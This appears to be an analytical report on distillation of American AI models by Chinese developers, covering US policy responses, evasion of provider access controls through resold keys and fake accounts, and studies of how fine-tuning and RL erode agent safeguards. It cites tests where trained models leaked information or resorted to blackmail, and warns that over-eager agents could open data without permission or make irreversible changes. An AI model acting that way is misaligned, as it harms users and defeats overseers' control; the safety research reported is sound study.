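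Chinese developers who buy access through resellers break several rules regardless of whether they use the outputs for training. OpenAI forbids buying or selling API keys and bypassing its usage limits, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows use outside the countries it supports. So Anthropic can close a DeepSeek account without deciding whether rubric grading counts as distillation.

### From the White House memo to the September advisory

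In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he promised in his memo to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's writers doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

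According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also predicted that models built on distillation would lose their position as companies got better at detecting it. That is plausible for a developer that needs fresh recordings from each new American model or depends on a closed grader. It applies less to environments a developer already has, at least until the tasks become too easy for its models.

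In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance, cheap subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. They write that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another. Model developers, cloud companies and resellers may therefore each see only part of a campaign, so the agencies want them to compare records.

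High-volume grading and user simulation should be easier to detect from these signs than environment writing, because a developer sending 15,000 requests at a normal pace doesn't need to run a new account at its limit.

Finally, the agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from the answers. Like the silent policy that Anthropic dropped in June, this would harm honest customers whom a provider wrongly suspected. The agencies also report that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

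Going by the definition in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the advisory uses "distillation" loosely enough to cover the hybrid route. The agencies also say that Alibaba distilled customer-service dialogue from Claude and GPT-5, which could mean either recordings of a good assistant or messages from a simulated customer. The advice on monitoring accounts applies in either case.

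SCSP focuses on authorisation rather than a technical definition of distillation. It treats distillation as a normal development method and objects to developers who use deception or get around access controls to copy a competitor's abilities. By that standard, a developer can buy a model's verdicts with permission but not through a fake account, regardless of how it uses them.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

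In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In the story, carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reported that researchers have American models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems to produce training data for smaller Chinese models. It said the practice has spread from academic experiments into industry, where companies have built software to automate it and specialist workers prepare the data.

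The examples mostly involve copied material. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan described training a smaller model to organise teams of AI agents with the help of plans written by GPT-4o.

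In an example closer to grading, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in other languages, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. They used the scores to select training text rather than to reward the smaller models' own attempts.

The Reuters story gives no example of a closed model rewarding a student during RL or playing its customer, though published Chinese research includes such examples. Zhao and colleagues, also at Meituan, openly reported using GPT-4o to play the customer throughout training. Reuters' examples therefore can't show how common the hybrid route is, particularly since the story defines distillation as having a teacher produce answers or demonstrate tasks.

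At a July meeting in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese officials that some collection of model output might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

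The dispute over theft may be harder to resolve for tasks and verdicts than for recordings. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer, though Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. A company that complains about stolen answers can at least point to its own text in the training data, while one that complains about stolen verdicts, which may be just a list of ones and zeros, has to argue that it owned the judgement behind them.

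### Chips as an indirect limit

The US government can also restrict the computing power that a student needs. A chip shortage should usually hurt the hybrid route more than cloning, because the student has to generate its own rollouts. OpenThoughts-Agent's results show that this isn't always true, but the largest RL runs need a lot of hardware no matter who writes the tasks.

Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic supports such restrictions partly because it believes distillation at scale needs advanced chips too.

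### Proposals to change the law

The Center for Data Innovation says the bill before Congress relies heavily on violations of terms of service. If so, the bill would probably cover the use of frontier models as graders, task writers and simulated customers, because the three companies' terms cover those uses. It would also let those companies influence what counts as an offence by changing their terms.

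Thompson, by contrast, proposes in Stratechery that Congress declare the collection of training data to be fair use, which would protect closed developers from copyright claims. In return, Congress would ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He argues that closed developers built their models from other people's writing on the open internet, so they have a weak case for stopping others from learning from those models. He also thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of ordinary API queries.

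In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues that the current terms handicap American open developers. Sequoia notes that Thinking Machines started the supervised training of its Inkling model with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, which it could not legally have done with GPT or Claude. Sequoia adds that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, and that China could stop releasing its best models.

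The complaint about unequal treatment is convincing. Developers that obey the terms give up the help of closed models, which developers using fake accounts get until they are caught. The size of this disadvantage is less certain, because open models can already fill many of the same roles, at least on short tasks. The 69% figure shows how popular Qwen is with people who adapt models, but they might choose it for its price, range of sizes or quality, regardless of the terms for Claude and GPT.

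Anthropic defends the restrictions by arguing that a competitor shouldn't be able to use its investment against it, and that it can't monitor a model trained on Claude's outputs or ensure that the model has safety controls. A right to distil would also reduce the reward for building a better model. Thompson expects the leading companies to do well anyway, because they serve their models more cheaply and their customers are used to their products.

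Sequoia proposes a compromise in which closed developers would sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. Buyers would get access some time after a model's release, for defined abilities, with metering and audits, and the most sensitive biological and cyber skills could stay off limits. If the developers refused to create such a market, the government could make access a condition of large federal AI contracts. This market would suit the hybrid route well, because a provider could sell a million verdicts on coding tasks or a thousand environments as a product, and the buyer would declare its purpose, which can't be determined from its traffic.

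If Congress defined distillation as training on copied answers, the law Thompson describes would still let a company forbid customers to use its model as a grader or task writer. A broader definition would remove that ban from the contract, but the company could still hide its model's reasoning, refuse requests about hacking, or charge more for grading than an open developer could pay.

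## Whether safeguards and dangerous skills pass to the trained model

Closed developers also object to distillation on safety grounds. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build into their models. It said dangerous abilities would therefore spread without those safeguards, especially if the distilled models' weights were released. Anthropic gave no test results to support this argument.

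Some safeguards, such as request filters and account checks, are outside the model. No training method copies these, and anyone who runs open weights can leave them out, whether or not the model learned from Claude. The other safeguards are learned tendencies to refuse, stored in the model's weights. Most student models already have some of these tendencies, so further training can remove refusals as well as fail to add them.

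### What a clone copies

A clone can copy only the refusals in its recordings, and there may be few. A developer that keeps only the recordings that pass its verifier will normally discard refusals, because a refused task is unfinished. Closed models may also refuse less when they act as agents. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. With a safety-reasoning step and an explicit refusal tool, they refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones.

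Refusals that appear only under special conditions are hard to copy. The teacher models in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) refused almost every request containing a planted trigger, but students trained on their text picked up little of this behavior, though broad traits carried over better.

Imitation can also weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on demonstrations of harmless web and coding tasks, then gave them harmful tasks.

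| Student | Tasks | Harmful tasks completed (%) | Harmful tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| | Code | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| | Code | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| | Code | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |

All three models refused less often on the code tasks after training. On the web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training but completed far more of the harmful tasks, so a drop in refusals can't explain the increase. They had become better at using websites or more willing to try.

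Training on trajectories can also make a model less safe in other ways. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use trajectories and tested whether it would leak information or resort to blackmail. Even when the trajectories were written to be harmless, the model did so in 15.5% of tests, substantially more often than before this training. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), models distilled from a deliberately unsafe agent became more destructive when instructions were ambiguous, though they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions.

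The evidence on cloning mostly supports Anthropic's prediction, but it also shows that a student model can lose safeguards even without illicit access to Claude.

### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

A student that learns only from rewards has no refusals to copy. Whether it keeps its own depends partly on how refusing relates to success. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive this for RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the change in the share of safe answers is

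change = Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g / β)

Here, s is the chance that a given kind of answer is safe, g is the chance that it earns the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the share of safe answers stays the same.

That is plausible for maths problems, which nobody has reason to refuse, but less plausible for an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks. Suppose a student declines 10% of its practice tasks and gets no reward for declining, while its attempts have a g of 0.5. If β is also 0.5, w is 1 for declining and 2.72 for attempting, so the share of tasks it declines falls to 3.9%. The formula covers only the training tasks, so experiments are needed to show whether the change spreads to harmful requests.

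Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on maths or code. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points with RL and rose by 25 with supervised training. The average hides some differences, which are visible in the largest set, with 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths, GRPO | 62.6 → 52.6 |
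| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths, another algorithm | 62.6 → 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on maths | 26.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3 → 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on maths | 14.3 → 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on maths | 9.9 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 |

The improvement on this set comes entirely from a maths model that initially gave harmful answers most of the time. The model that was safest at the start got almost 6 points worse on this set, although it changed little on the four smaller sets. RL still damaged that model much less than supervised training did.

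*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a contrasting result on one measure. On ordinary prompts, students distilled from a reasoning model stayed closer to the original model's level of toxicity than students trained with GRPO or ordinary supervised training. However, the distilled students produced stereotypes about twice as often as the original. None of the models in these two studies was trained as an agent.

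### Safety before and after training a search agent

The closest test on agents is *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), in which Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer ordinary factual questions by searching. The reward depended on a correct final answer and the right format, with no language model as grader. They then gave the models harmful requests and used a separate model to score how firmly the trained models refused and how safe their searches were.

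In normal use, refusal scores hardly changed, going from 91.8 to 92.5 out of 100 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. The trained Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime. But when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, the safety of the searches fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, relative to the same models before RL. The trained models often followed one harmful search with several more.

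Yang, Padarha and colleagues explain that searches worded like the question help find its answer, so RL rewards such searches whatever the question is about. An ordinary refusal test would have missed the damage. They restored safety to its earlier level within 200 steps by penalizing searches whose internal representation moved in a harmful direction. The penalty didn't hurt accuracy and required only 0.3% more computing.

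### When no tool fits

The only direct evidence on the hybrid route is a small result from Agent World Model. Its 8-billion-parameter student improved overall on BFCLv3, but its score for declining to call a tool when none was suitable fell from 76.42% to 70.80%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that their format reward is responsible. It requires a student to list the available tools and then make at least one successful call. A student that lists the tools and then declines because none of them fits gets −1, while one that tries and fails gets 0. In a group with three failed attempts and one such refusal, GRPO would give each failure an advantage of 0.58 and the refusal −1.73. Some of the tasks were impossible, so the reward sometimes penalised correct refusals.

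Only one of the three students showed the drop. The 4-billion-parameter student went from 73.93% to 73.70%, and the largest rose from 77.94% to 78.37%, though it also trained for fewer steps.

This isn't evidence about harmful requests, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. A model that is asked for the weather and has only a currency converter should decline because it can't help, but it may have all the tools that a harmful request needs. A student could therefore become worse at noticing missing tools and still refuse to help with a fraud, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues do warn that an over-eager agent, never trained on access control, could open data without permission or make irreversible changes.

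### What a student takes from its grader

A closed grader might pass on some of its caution. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 RL runs to study what student models inherit from their graders. Two students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

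The graders' knowledge hardly passed to the student. Even with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader, the Llama student corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. But the graders' doubts about a whole kind of question passed on easily. One strict grader, an open Qwen model, rejected 11 of the student's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The student then refused to name 98% of these capitals that it had known before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still knew most of them.

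To check the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. With a more lenient grader, this change raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal the loss.

A few consistent verdicts can therefore teach a student to refuse a whole category, but here refusing earned half a point, and most agent training gives no reward for it. If GPT-5 gave 0 to every attempt at a kind of task it judged unacceptable, and refusals also got 0, all the rewards in the group would be equal and the student would learn nothing from them. A developer who wants the student to learn the grader's caution has to reward refusals. Yue and Vance ran one experiment with a refusal task, but it didn't settle the question because the graders' rejections didn't cluster by category.

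Graders can also pass on personality traits. Besides the animal preferences, Kim and Choi tested graders that were told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive and that scored only invented syllables or numbers. In some settings, the students' descriptions of themselves shifted toward the grader's trait, but the choices those descriptions implied shifted by at most about one percentage point. Here too, the graders were copies of the student's own starting model.

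*Imprinting* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Students became more or less willing to accept harm depending on their teacher, even when the teacher only scored text the student had written. That method, on-policy distillation, uses the teacher's probability for each token, which gives the student far more information than a verdict on a finished rollout.

### Paying the student to refuse

Developers can include training tasks that the agent should refuse. Suppose someone other than Mei Davis asks the shop's agent to send her refund to another card. The database should stay unchanged, so ordinary checking code can reward the agent for leaving it alone. Gao and colleagues' airline customer, who lies about a cancelled flight to get compensation, already gives the student this kind of practice. But an agent can learn to enforce a store's policy and still help with a crime that the policy doesn't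 mention, so the tasks would also have to include harmful requests.

Training aimed at such requests can make agents safer. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trained an agent on its own failures, which cut harmful compliance on AgentHarm's cybercrime tasks from 78.1% to 15.6% and raised valid refusals from 9.4% to 78.1%. Later training for other goals doesn't always undo such gains. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept 84% of their safety gains after training for helpfulness, although that training used preferences between answers rather than RL on rollouts.

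Safeguards passed to an open model may not last, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites evidence that refusals added in post-training can weaken even when the new data is harmless, while safety instilled during pre-training holds up better.

### Refusals as a filter on tasks

The hybrid route seems safer than cloning in one respect, because a developer has to ask the closed model to write plainly harmful tasks or grade attempts at them, and the provider can refuse. But a filter on one model may only redirect the work to other models, as Fable's cybersecurity filter apparently did with Z.ai.

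If the filter removes every harmful request from the practice tasks, the student never sees a request it should refuse. Unless the developer adds some harmful requests, completing the task is always the right answer during training.

The main objection to relying on the filter is that most skills a harmful agent needs are ordinary. An agent that can find its way around unfamiliar software, use a command line and recover from errors over a long task can use those skills for an attacker as well as for a shop. A provider that refused to write tasks about fixing bugs or processing log files would lose its honest customers. Hahm and colleagues' results support this objection, since their students practised only harmless tasks and still completed more of the harmful ones. A filter on specialised subjects such as chemistry or biology could hold back more, because practice in a simulated shop won't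 teach a student what it doesn't already know about them.

Open-weight models already have a good deal of the general skill. The Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained could fix almost three-quarters of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before that training, and Kimi K3 completed a multi-step cyberattack scenario once in ten attempts. A one-in-ten success rate is more serious when an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent and failures had no consequences, twenty of them would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

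Neither result shows that a closed model's tasks or grades produced the skill. The US agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude data, but they don't distinguish tasks and grades from recordings.
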